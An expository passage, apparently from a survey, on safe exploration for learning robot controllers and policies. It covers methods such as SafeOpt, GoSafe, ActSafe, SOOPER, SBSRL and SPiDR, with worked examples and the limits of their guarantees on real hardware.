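In the last experiments, the drone flew a circle with a radius of 1 m, first at 1 m/s, with limits on both the tracking error and the angular velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added the flying speed to the model as a context, an input that the algorithm uses but doesn't choose. Because similar speeds need similar settings, the trials at 1 m/s showed which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds. The speed was raised gradually to 1.8 m/s, where the tracking error reached its limit, and the algorithm tried only safe settings along the way.

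### From settings to states

Between SafeOpt trials, the drone returns to its starting position and can then use any setting in the safe set. SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, applies the same idea to a rover, which lacks this freedom because it has to drive from one place to the next. SafeMDP's Gaussian process predicts the safety of states and actions rather than controller settings. One such action is driving between two map cells.

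Because the rover may not be able to return to its start, SafeMDP also checks for a safe way back. Without this check, the rover could roll down a ledge onto flat ground that passes the safety threshold and be trapped because it can't climb back up. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the rover explores all the terrain it can safely reach, and does so without breaking the constraint.

In SafeMDP, the rover gets a measurement at each state it visits, whereas SafeOpt gets only one result from each complete trial. But SafeMDP needs known dynamics to check that the rover can get back, and on a real slope, wheel slip or a motor fault could still stop it from returning.

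### Safe regions with a gap between them

SafeOpt can only reach settings that connect to the first one through other safe settings. Suppose an arm has to reach past a post, and the setting is how far its path bends to the left or right. Every path through the middle hits the post. If the arm starts with a safe path on the left, SafeOpt will find the best path on the left, but it will never try the right, even if the paths there are much shorter. Its optimality guarantee covers only the settings it can safely reach.

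*GoSafe* (2021) crosses such gaps by interrupting trials when necessary. While the arm tries a setting outside the safe set, the algorithm monitors the arm's state. If the arm is about to leave the states from which a known safe controller can recover, that controller takes over and the trial ends. If the arm completes the trial without being interrupted, the new setting counts as safe, and the algorithm can explore around it as SafeOpt would. In the example, a trial in the middle would end before the arm touched the post, while a trial on the right would succeed and give the algorithm a second safe region to explore.

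GoSafe must identify the states from which the backup controller can recover. It does this during the earlier, cautious stage of the search by modelling safety as a function of both the setting and the robot's starting state. Under further conditions, the search then converges to the best safe setting overall. The robot must have sensors that measure its full state and be able to switch controllers fast enough.

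Modelling safety over states, however, takes a lot of computation. *GoSafe* tested the algorithm on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, which has only four state variables. A seven-joint robot arm has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint. A later algorithm, GoSafeOpt, therefore stores the states that the robot passed through in safe trials, instead of modelling safety over all states, and switches to a backup when the robot strays too far from them. This made the approach practical for a robot arm, and its developers tested it on one.

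### Later robots

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that tuned controllers on hardware with Bayesian optimisation. Sixteen used safe exploration, while more than half used plain Bayesian optimisation with no safety constraint. Of the sixteen, they classify six as tests on laboratory demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five as tests on industrial systems. The rest include a legged robot and an autonomous racing car. The studies from 2025 include tests on a miniature racing car, an electric motor and high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The method has therefore spread well beyond the first quadrotor, although Stenger and colleagues note that tests on laboratory demonstrators mainly show that a new method works in principle.

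*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) aims to reduce SafeOpt's computation time. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe, instead uses a weighted average of the measured scores, giving closer settings more weight, and calculates the safe set from a limit on how fast the score can change between settings. The paper compares the two algorithms on a seven-joint Franka arm, in simulation and on the real robot. The arm has to reach a target position without hitting an obstacle while the algorithm tunes its impedance controller, which sets how stiffly the arm resists being pushed off course. The engineer must still supply CoLSafe's limit, which was 1.75 in these experiments.

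### Few trials, but also few parameters

Stenger and colleagues estimate that tuning a controller in this way can take only tens of experiments, while deep reinforcement learning without a model typically takes millions of interactions. Most of the saving comes from the controller, which already contains what control engineers know about the task and reacts to the robot's motion many times a second. The algorithm therefore only has to learn which few fixed numbers work best over a whole trial, rather than what to do in each state.

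The same design limits what the robot can learn. Even with perfect gains, a position controller can't learn to open a door. Someone also has to design a suitable controller first, which Stenger and colleagues say can take considerable expertise.

The search quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. In the first quadrotor experiment, each gain had a range of 0.7 and a length scale of 0.05, so the range was 14 length scales wide. Two gains give $14^2 = 196$ patches one length scale wide, and the algorithm needed only 30 trials because it measured coarsely and stayed within the safe part. Seven gains would give $14^7$, or about 105 million patches, and a trial provides little information about distant ones. A longer length scale would reduce the number, but it is a stronger assumption about safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in high dimensions, choosing the next setting is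 computationally demanding and a suitable Gaussian process is difficult to specify. Most of the hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tuned fewer than ten parameters.

An engineer can sometimes reduce the number of parameters before the search begins. Stenger and colleagues describe work on walking robots that used simulations to reduce a search over 50 parameters to one over 2. This again requires a reasonable model of the robot, since two settings that look similar in a poor simulator may behave very differently on the hardware. A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, so researchers who want to learn a whole policy safely usually model the robot's dynamics instead of the score of each setting.

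## Exploring with a learned model and a safe fallback policy

Each trial provides much more data for learning a dynamics model than the single score SafeOpt uses, because every time step shows how the robot moved after one action. At 60 steps a second, ten seconds of driving provide 600 such measurements. A computer can then test new policies on the model, so that the robot runs only those that look safe.

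The model will be wrong in places, especially where the robot has never been. Methods of this kind therefore keep track of every model that still fits the data and accept a policy only if it meets the constraint under all of them, an approach called pessimism. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 3 m/s, and the engineer knows only that its brakes can slow it at between 2 and 4 m/s². The car needs between 1.1 and 2.25 m to stop, so a pessimistic planner rejects a policy that brakes 2 m from the wall and accepts one that brakes at 2.5 m. If braking at 2.5 m narrows the range to between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s², the planner can next accept braking at 1.6 m, because the car would stop within 1.55 m even at 2.9 m/s². A planner that used the middle of the first range, 3 m/s², would have accepted 1.6 m from the start, and the car would have crashed if its brakes managed only 2.5 m/s².

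For the first run, every method of this kind assumes that some policy is safe under every model in the initial range, and most assume that the engineer already has such a policy.

### Staying where the robot can recover

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) define safety as the ability to recover. They split the dynamics into a model the engineer knows and an error the robot has to learn, and describe the error with a Gaussian process. The robot must stay in its policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings it back to a goal state. For a balancing pendulum, the goal state is upright and at rest.

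To find this region, the engineer supplies a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. If the policy lowers $v$ at every state where $v \le c$, apart from the goal itself, a robot that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the algorithm checks the worst case, at each point of a grid of states:

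$$v\big(\mu(x,u)\big) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) \;<\; v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\beta\sigma$ is the width of the confidence interval around it, and $L_v$ limits how fast $v$ can change. The last term is a margin for the states between grid points, and it shrinks with the grid spacing $\tau$. Suppose $v$ is 2 at some state, the predicted value after the next action is 1.7, and the uncertainty adds 0.4. The worst case is 2.1, which is above 2, so the algorithm can't certify the action. If data from nearby states reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the worst case is 1.8, and the algorithm can certify the action if the grid margin is below 0.2.

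The algorithm alternates between picking the policy with the largest certified region and taking a measurement inside that region where the model is least certain. With a chosen probability, the certified region always lies within the true safe region, so the guarantee covers every state the robot passes through. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost. In simulation, a neural network policy learned to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

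For this method, the engineer has to supply the rough model, the Lyapunov function, limits on how fast the dynamics can change, and a first policy that works near the goal. The grid grows as quickly with the number of state variables as it does in reachability analysis. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds that the method assumes a simulator it can query freely, which a robot learning from its own runs does not have.

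In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead plan a short trajectory at each time step. They compute confidence intervals around the whole predicted trajectory and require it to end in a set of states where a safe action is certain to exist. Their method is a predictive safety filter that uses a learned model. They used it to explore the dynamics of an inverted pendulum and to learn a task on a cart-pole. According to As and colleagues, planners of this type are safe during learning, but they take a lot of computation to run in real time and are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

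### Approving whole policies

ActSafe checks a policy before the episode and then runs it to the end. Its constraint is the usual CMDP limit on expected cost over an episode of $T$ steps. Let $\mathcal M_n$ be the set of dynamics models that still fit the data before episode $n$. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst of them:

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi,f).$$

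A learner that only runs the highest-reward policy it can already certify as safe may never find the best one. In the car example, suppose the first safe policy drives so slowly that the car hardly needs its brakes. A faster policy would get more reward, but the planner can't certify it without knowing how well the brakes work, and driving slowly doesn't provide that information.

ActSafe therefore learns in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and rewards the policy for visiting states where the model is uncertain, choosing only among policies it considers safe. As the uncertainty shrinks, it considers more policies safe. In the second stage, it switches to the task reward.

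As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy meets the constraint. They also prove that after a finite number of episodes, the algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can reach by safe steps. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, normally distributed noise and at least one policy known to be safe. It also limits the complexity of the dynamics in the same way that SafeOpt's proof limits the complexity of the score. The theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how long learning will take. Its bound on the number of episodes grows with $T^6/\epsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length $T$ multiplies the bound by at least 64.

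The exact rule for adding new policies is just as cautious. It accepts a policy that resembles an approved one, after adding a cost allowance for the difference between their actions. For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, and dynamics and costs that change by at most one unit per unit of action. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 at every step, the allowance is about 100, the maximum possible cost of the episode. The practical version of ActSafe drops this rule and tests each policy directly against the plausible models.

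With a Gaussian process model, this version violated no safety constraints while learning about a simulated pendulum and cart-pole in ten episodes. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction did violate them. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than its less cautious competitors. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that learn the same dynamics, and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. Untrained networks can't predict danger, so each run began with 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than other algorithms in Safety Gym. The warm-up was under 5% of the data, but on a robot that acts 60 times a second, it would mean almost an hour of unprotected driving.

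### A cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the warm-up with a policy prior, a cautious policy that already satisfies the constraint but does the task poorly. Its algorithm, SOOPER, switches to this policy during an episode whenever continuing would be too risky.

The engineer can train a policy prior in a simulator, with extra caution to allow for the simulator's errors, or on recorded data, with a penalty for leaving the states that the data cover. The prior must satisfy the constraint under every dynamics model that is plausible before online learning starts. In practice, someone has to bound how much the simulator could differ from the real robot.

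SOOPER next needs to know what handing over would cost. It estimates the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy prior $\hat\pi$ from there on:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation, so SOOPER estimates the cost with the average model and adds a penalty at each step, equal to the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$ times a weight $\lambda$. Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true cost if $\lambda$ is large enough and the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence intervals.

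During the episode, SOOPER also keeps a running total of the cost so far. Before each action it computes

$$\Phi = \underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)$$

and compares it with the budget $d$. If $\Phi < d$, the robot takes the learner's action. Otherwise the policy prior takes over, and in the proof it stays in control for the rest of the episode.

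The table applies this rule to a car with a budget of 10, ignoring the discount. The third column is the cost the average model predicts if the prior takes over after the proposed action.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Learner |
| Close to an obstacle, early in training | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | Policy prior |
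| Same place, after more data | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Learner |
| Same place, after a harder knock | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | Policy prior |

The safety proof resembles the one for filters that keep a braking manoeuvre in reserve. The learner takes an action only if the check shows that handing over to the fallback policy afterwards would keep the expected total within the budget. If the next proposal fails the check, the robot can therefore still hand over in time. The first step has no earlier check, so the proof relies on the assumption about the policy prior instead.

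The running total lets the robot go where the prior never would. A car that has hit nothing so far has its whole budget left and can pass closer to an obstacle than one that has already had a collision. This suits costs such as wear or minor damage better than a rule such as "never touch a person", for which the engineer would have to set the budget near zero.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy meets the constraint, starting with the first. The guarantee covers only expected cost, as is usual for a CMDP. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states as an open problem.

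### Planning that ends where the fallback would start

SOOPER changes the simulated training task to keep the learner from relying on the policy prior as a fallback. A simulated trajectory ends when the prior would take over on the robot. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would collect from that state onward.

Suppose this estimate is 20. Training favours a route that never triggers the fallback if the learner can find one that earns 35 from the same point, but handing over is better if the best such route earns only 15. The engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty for interventions, which caused trouble for Thumm and colleagues, because the reward lost by handing over serves as the penalty. Wendl and colleagues also tested a version without these endings, which continued to incur high costs in simulated cart-pole and race-car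 tasks, while the full version used its fallback less and less.

The simulated task has no separate safety constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. SOOPER makes the robot explore by adding a bonus to the task reward for visiting uncertain states. The robot therefore works on the task from the start, without ActSafe's separate exploration stage.

This allows a guarantee on performance during learning. Regret is the reward lost because the robot doesn't yet use the best safe policy $\pi^*$. With $\bar\pi_n$ for the learner and fallback together in episode $n$, the total regret over $N$ episodes satisfies

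$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le \mathcal O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that the data could have given about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the total regret, so the average loss per episode would halve. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound only implies that the average loss vanishes if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition. For rougher ones, the theorem may say nothing useful about performance, though its safety part still holds. ActSafe's theorem, by comparison, covers only the final policy and allows any amount of lost reward before that.

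Wendl and colleagues tested how much the policy prior contributes beyond safety. They took a prior trained on a Safety Gym task and halved the radius of the target, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned the new task quickly, while two methods that trained their learner from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes. A fallback that can do part of the task was also more useful than one that can only stop. With a hand-written braking controller as its fallback, SOOPER stayed safe but learned more slowly, even though its learner still started from the prior.

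### Testing a policy on sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that uncertainty penalties make a robot too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete dynamics models at random from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe on each of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M .$$

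If $M$ is large enough, at least one sample will probably be close to the real dynamics. Nobody can tell which one, so the policy has to satisfy the safety constraint under all of them. A sample is close if it differs from the real dynamics by at most $\zeta$ in every state variable, for every state and action. Since even the closest sample is slightly wrong, the algorithm tightens the budget by $\Delta_\zeta$ to account for this error. After each episode, it also clips the samples to the confidence intervals updated with the new data.

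The number of samples needed is

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)} .$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, and $B$ bounds how far the real dynamics depart from the engineer's prior model. The small-ball exponent $\phi(\zeta)$ measures how unlikely a random function from the Gaussian process is to stay within $\zeta$ of its mean. The expression $e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$ is a lower bound on the probability that one sample is close to the truth. The formula ensures that the probability of all $M$ samples missing the truth is at most $\delta$.

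With $B=1$, an exponent of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, a sample for a system with one state variable is close with probability at least $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, so 12 samples are enough. With four state variables, this lower bound falls to $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, and the algorithm needs about 1,200 samples. With seven, as in a small race car, it needs about 109,000.

An exponent of 1 is also optimistic, because $\zeta$ usually has to be tiny. The tightening is $\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, $\zeta$ must be five millionths for a tightening of one unit. Random functions rarely match the truth that closely, so the exponent would be far above 1 and the number of samples impractically large. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as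 a worst case for a very general class of problems and report that far fewer samples worked in their experiments.

SBSRL treats exploration as a second constraint. The uncertainty accumulated along each policy's predicted trajectory must reach a set threshold. If the threshold is 3 and the highest-reward safe policy would accumulate 5, the constraint has no effect. If that policy would accumulate only 1, the algorithm must choose a more informative one. When no safe policy can reach 3, the model is accurate enough on all of them, so exploration ends and the algorithm returns the highest-reward safe policy.

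The safety theorem again covers the expected cost of every episode, and it holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% if $\delta=0.05$. The search ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can reach. That number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ and the cube of the information gain. Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can't cross a gap between separate groups of safe policies.

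In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, planning with 30 sampled models met the constraint in every episode, while planning with the average model violated it in both tasks. Under the lemma, with four state variables and the illustrative values above, 30 samples have only about a 7% chance of including a close model. The main experiments also used a faster sampling method that draws new values at every time step, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem therefore can't explain why there were no violations, although the comparison shows that using several models instead of one helped.

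SOOPER checks each action during an episode and can switch to the fallback policy partway through. SBSRL does all its checking beforehand and then runs the chosen policy to the end, so it can't switch if the model turns out to be wrong.

### Which functions the robot has to learn

In the theory behind ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, only the dynamics are unknown. The reward and cost functions are given, so the planner can compute the cost of any simulated trajectory, even one through states the robot has never visited. The theorems therefore require the safety function as a known input. The abstracts mention unknown or uncertain dynamics, which a reader could easily take to mean that the robot also discovers what is dangerous.

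SOOPER's implementation does learn the reward and cost, along with the dynamics. Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend the proof to this case. The robot fits a model to the costs it has observed, and the planner uses the upper end of the confidence interval,

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \mu^c_n(s,a) + \beta_n\,\sigma^c_n(s,a),$$

in place of the true cost. An unfamiliar state then counts as expensive until the robot has data about it. This requires a further assumption, that the cost function is smooth enough for nearby observations to be informative. The robot no longer needs a formula for the cost, but the engineer has to vouch for the formula's smoothness without knowing it. SBSRL's neural network version also learns both functions, in the form of critics that estimate total reward and cost.

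The policy prior also requires safety knowledge. Unless it comes from a person who drives carefully without any formula, it has to be trained on a cost, either computed in a simulator or recorded with the offline data. A method that learns its cost model therefore still needs a safety function, but earlier, when the prior is trained.

The race-car experiments show the difference between a known cost and a learned one. Wendl and colleagues define the car's cost at each step as

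$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf 1\big[\lVert x_t-p_i\rVert<\rho_i\big]\,E_t + \mathbf 1\big[x_t\notin\mathcal V\big].$$

Each $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first part adds the car's kinetic energy $E_t$ when the car is within radius $\rho_i$ of obstacle $i$, so a collision at twice the speed has four times the cost. The second adds 1 whenever the car is outside the arena $\mathcal V$. The engineer knows this formula and the positions of the obstacles, but the learner receives only the resulting cost values. The formula violates the smoothness assumption because the cost jumps from zero to the full kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle.

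### Learning on a race car

SOOPER and SBSRL learned on the same kind of physical robot, a fast remote-controlled car that acts 60 times a second. At 3 m/s, for example, the car would move 5 cm between actions. It has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. A motion-capture system tracks its position, and delays in the measurements and motors make it harder to control.

For the main SOOPER experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the policy prior in a simulator based on the car's physics, then continued learning on the robot. They repeated this in five separate training runs, each with a different random seed. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as it had with the prior, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

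In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues learned the prior from recordings of the real car instead. The recordings contained 25,000 transitions, each made up of one action and the state that followed. They estimate that this took roughly ten minutes of real time, of which the driving itself, at 60 Hz, accounts for about seven. The simulator-trained policy drove the car during the recordings, so this version still relied partly on a simulator. Across five seeds, the car again improved while meeting the constraint.

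Vignola and colleagues used the same set-up for SBSRL. They also trained the models and critics on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but poor policy before the car learned online. The car then drove 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its reward rose above that of the initial policy, and its cost stayed within the budget. For comparison, they ran a version that started from the same data but enforced the constraint only on the average of the cost estimates. It incurred higher costs during learning.

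"Safe" in these experiments can include some contact. Vignola and colleagues set the budget at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. Both papers also plot averages over the runs. Three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 40 would average 13.3 and appear to meet a budget of 15, although one of them went far over. An average is the right test of a constraint on expected cost, but three or five runs give only a rough estimate of that cost.

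The results are nevertheless stronger evidence for learning on hardware than the earlier results on simulated pendulums. The car updated a neural network policy from its own driving, at high speed and among obstacles. It started with either a few minutes of recorded driving or training in a simulator. People still had to bring the car back for each new episode, and the obstacles were tyres, which are relatively safe to hit.

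### Where the neural networks leave the theorems

The proofs concern Gaussian processes, but the race car used ensembles of neural networks. A straightforward Gaussian process is already too slow to fit with 25,000 transitions. Vignola and colleagues handle the delays by giving the networks a window of recent measurements and actions, which turns seven state variables and two actions into 45 inputs.

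The main reason the safety proofs may not apply to the car is calibration. All the theorems require that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence intervals everywhere. For a Gaussian process, this follows from the smoothness assumption. An ensemble estimates its uncertainty only from the disagreement between its networks, which can be small even where all of them are wrong. If five networks have seen the car brake only on a dry floor, they may agree closely on its stopping distance and all be wrong about a wet one. Wendl and colleagues report that the disagreement was a reliable measure of uncertainty in their experiments, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be reliable on other tasks.

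SBSRL departs furthest from its theorem in practice. The car's policy had to be safe under five networks, whereas the lemma would require about 109,000 samples even with generous values, and nothing ensures that any of the five is close to the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". In a simulated cart-pole task, five networks were enough to stay safe throughout learning, and larger ensembles kept the robot further from the limit but slightly reduced its reward.

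In SOOPER, the gap shows in the penalty weight $\lambda$. The proof sets it to

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, seven state variables, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ comes to about 7,200. An uncertainty of a thousandth would then add 7 to the estimated cost at every step, and the policy prior would almost never give up control. In practice $\lambda$ is a setting that the engineer chooses. On a simulated cart-pole, higher values made SOOPER keep to its constraint more consistently, while lower ones earned more reward.

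The theorems also assume that the algorithm finds the best policy that meets the constraints, but the implementations train networks for a fixed number of updates, which may not find it. An inaccurate cost critic can cause SBSRL to accept an unsafe policy or SOOPER to switch to its fallback policy too late.

The simulated tests give some idea of how much these departures matter. In five tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior was trained on, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning, and no competing method that also stayed within budget performed clearly better. SOOPER still stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, a kind of noise the proof does not cover. They attribute this to the prior, which was trained without such noise but was cautious enough to leave room for it.

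## Training in simulation and transferring the finished policy

SOOPER's race car got its first policy from a simulator and then kept learning on the track. Many engineers instead do all the learning in a simulator and load the finished policy onto the robot. Researchers call the transfer zero-shot if the policy runs on the robot without further training.

In a simulator, failures are harmless and data can be collected quickly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a humanoid learned to squat over about 590 million simulated steps. At 50 actions a second, one physical robot would need about 137 days of uninterrupted practice, but the simulator ran 4,096 copies at once. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for 200 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics card.

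A simulator can also evaluate any safety function its designer can compute, although the engineer still has to decide what counts as unsafe. For example, the walking humanoid must keep its centre of pressure, the point where the ground's force acts, within the area spanned by its feet. This rule is easy to check because the simulator computes every contact force. Only the training uses this information, so the policy can work with poorer sensors. As and colleagues trained a simulated cart-pole from camera images alone, while the simulator computed the safety penalty from exact positions and speeds.

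### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches the robot exactly. Domain randomisation deals with this by training one policy on many simulated versions of the robot, with different masses, friction or motor strengths. The engineer picks a distribution $\mu$ for these parameters $\xi$, and the CMDP becomes an average over it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d .$$

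A policy can meet a collision budget on average and still be unsafe for a particular car. Suppose the engineer simulates ten cars whose brakes deliver 2.0, 2.2 and so on up to 3.8 m/s², and allows an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. If each car approaches a wall at 3 m/s and the policy brakes 2.1 m away, nine cars stop in time, but the one with the weakest brakes needs 2.25 m and crashes. The policy exactly meets the budget, yet if the real car has the weakest brakes, it will crash in every episode.

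Even checking the worst simulated car may not be enough, because the robot can differ from all of them. In an example from As and colleagues, one of two actions earns more reward. With illustrative numbers, the constraint allows at most a 55% probability of reaching an unsafe state. In every simulator, the probability is 55% for the higher-reward action and 50% for the other. On the robot, the probabilities are 60% and 55%. Training picks the higher-reward action because it meets the constraint in every simulator, but it breaks the constraint on the robot. The same happens however small the difference between simulator and robot is.

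Training over a wider range of simulator parameters doesn't necessarily help either. As and colleagues trained a race car in a simple simulator and tested it in a more realistic one that included tyre forces. Even when they widened the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car still violated its constraint. Varying the throttle parameter can't make up for forces that the training simulator leaves out.

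### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

SPiDR, which comes from some of the researchers behind ActSafe, adds pessimism to domain randomisation. It starts from a bound on how much the simulators can underestimate the robot's cost:

$$J_c(\pi,\text{robot}) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that simulator $\xi$ predicts and those the robot would reach. Roughly, it measures how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. The constant $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $L$ is 10 per metre and the simulators are off by an average of 1 mm per step, the last term is $99 \times 10 \times 0.001$, or about 1. If each collision has a cost of 1, errors of this size could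 make the simulated estimate too low by a whole collision.

Nobody can compute $D_\xi$ without data from the robot. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ randomised simulators. At each training step, all of them predict the next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions over the state variables:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

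Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy with $\tilde c$ in place of $c$. In three simulated walking tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the robot within budget.

For example, suppose three simulated cars can brake at up to 2, 3 and 4 m/s². After 0.1 s of full braking from 3 m/s, their speeds are 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6 m/s, so $v$ is about 0.0067 and, with $\lambda=50$, the penalty is about 0.33 per step. At half braking, the speeds differ half as much and the penalty per step is a quarter as large. The middle car takes ten steps to stop from 3 m/s at full braking and twenty at half braking, so the gentler stop has about half the total penalty. This pushes the learner towards braking early, which also leaves more room if the brakes are weak.

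### What the guarantee requires

As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within budget on the robot, in expectation, if the penalty is at least as large as the error term in the bound for the worst simulator. To connect this to disagreement, they show that with high probability

$$\max_\xi D_\xi(s,a) \le C_1 v(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n .$$

Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not the second. $\varepsilon$ bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the robot's dynamics and the randomised mixture. This divergence is infinite if the robot can move in a way that none of the simulators can produce. The assumption therefore rules out the missing tyre forces when they cause such motions.

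The proof also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. But simulators that share a mistake can agree closely, as SOOPER's networks can, and the penalty is then close to zero where it should be large. Because physical systems have noise, As and colleagues consider a minimum difference realistic, but the average prediction can still be wrong even when the noise is the right size.

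Since $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown before deployment, the engineer can't calculate the required $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. The engineer then tests the policy on the robot and lowers $\lambda$ to recover performance until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the starting value is high enough, which depends on the engineer's judgement of the simulator.

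### SPiDR on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues tested the finished policies on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten trials per policy. For the car, they used the same cost formula as in the SOOPER experiments. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, and each step had a cost of 1 if any joint was close to either end of its range, where the robot's legs can hit each other.

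SPiDR met the constraint on both robots, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the robots. SPiDR's extra caution sacrificed little reward. The car even earned more reward with SPiDR, because the faster policies from domain randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, reward dropped about equally for both methods between simulator and robot.

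As and colleagues also tried simply lowering the budget in the simulator, first to 7.5 and then to zero. The real car's costs fell but stayed above the limit, in part because the learner never found a policy that met a budget of zero. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, even those that the simulator predicts well.

In another comparison on the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier algorithm designed to withstand modelling errors, followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained on a single simulated robot without domain randomisation, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed.

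The results cover two robots and few trials, and the values of $\lambda$ come from tests on the same robots. The results are still direct evidence on transfer because As and colleagues measured the same constraint in simulation and on the hardware. For the Go1, that constraint concerned joint angles, which its sensors measure accurately, but the robot could meet it on average and still fall.

### A filter that stays in the simulator

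A control barrier function can filter a simulated robot's actions to keep it safe while it learns, as it would on hardware. The usual drawback is that the policy may depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train the policy so that the engineer can remove the filter before deployment. They want to remove it because a humanoid has little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of its own position.

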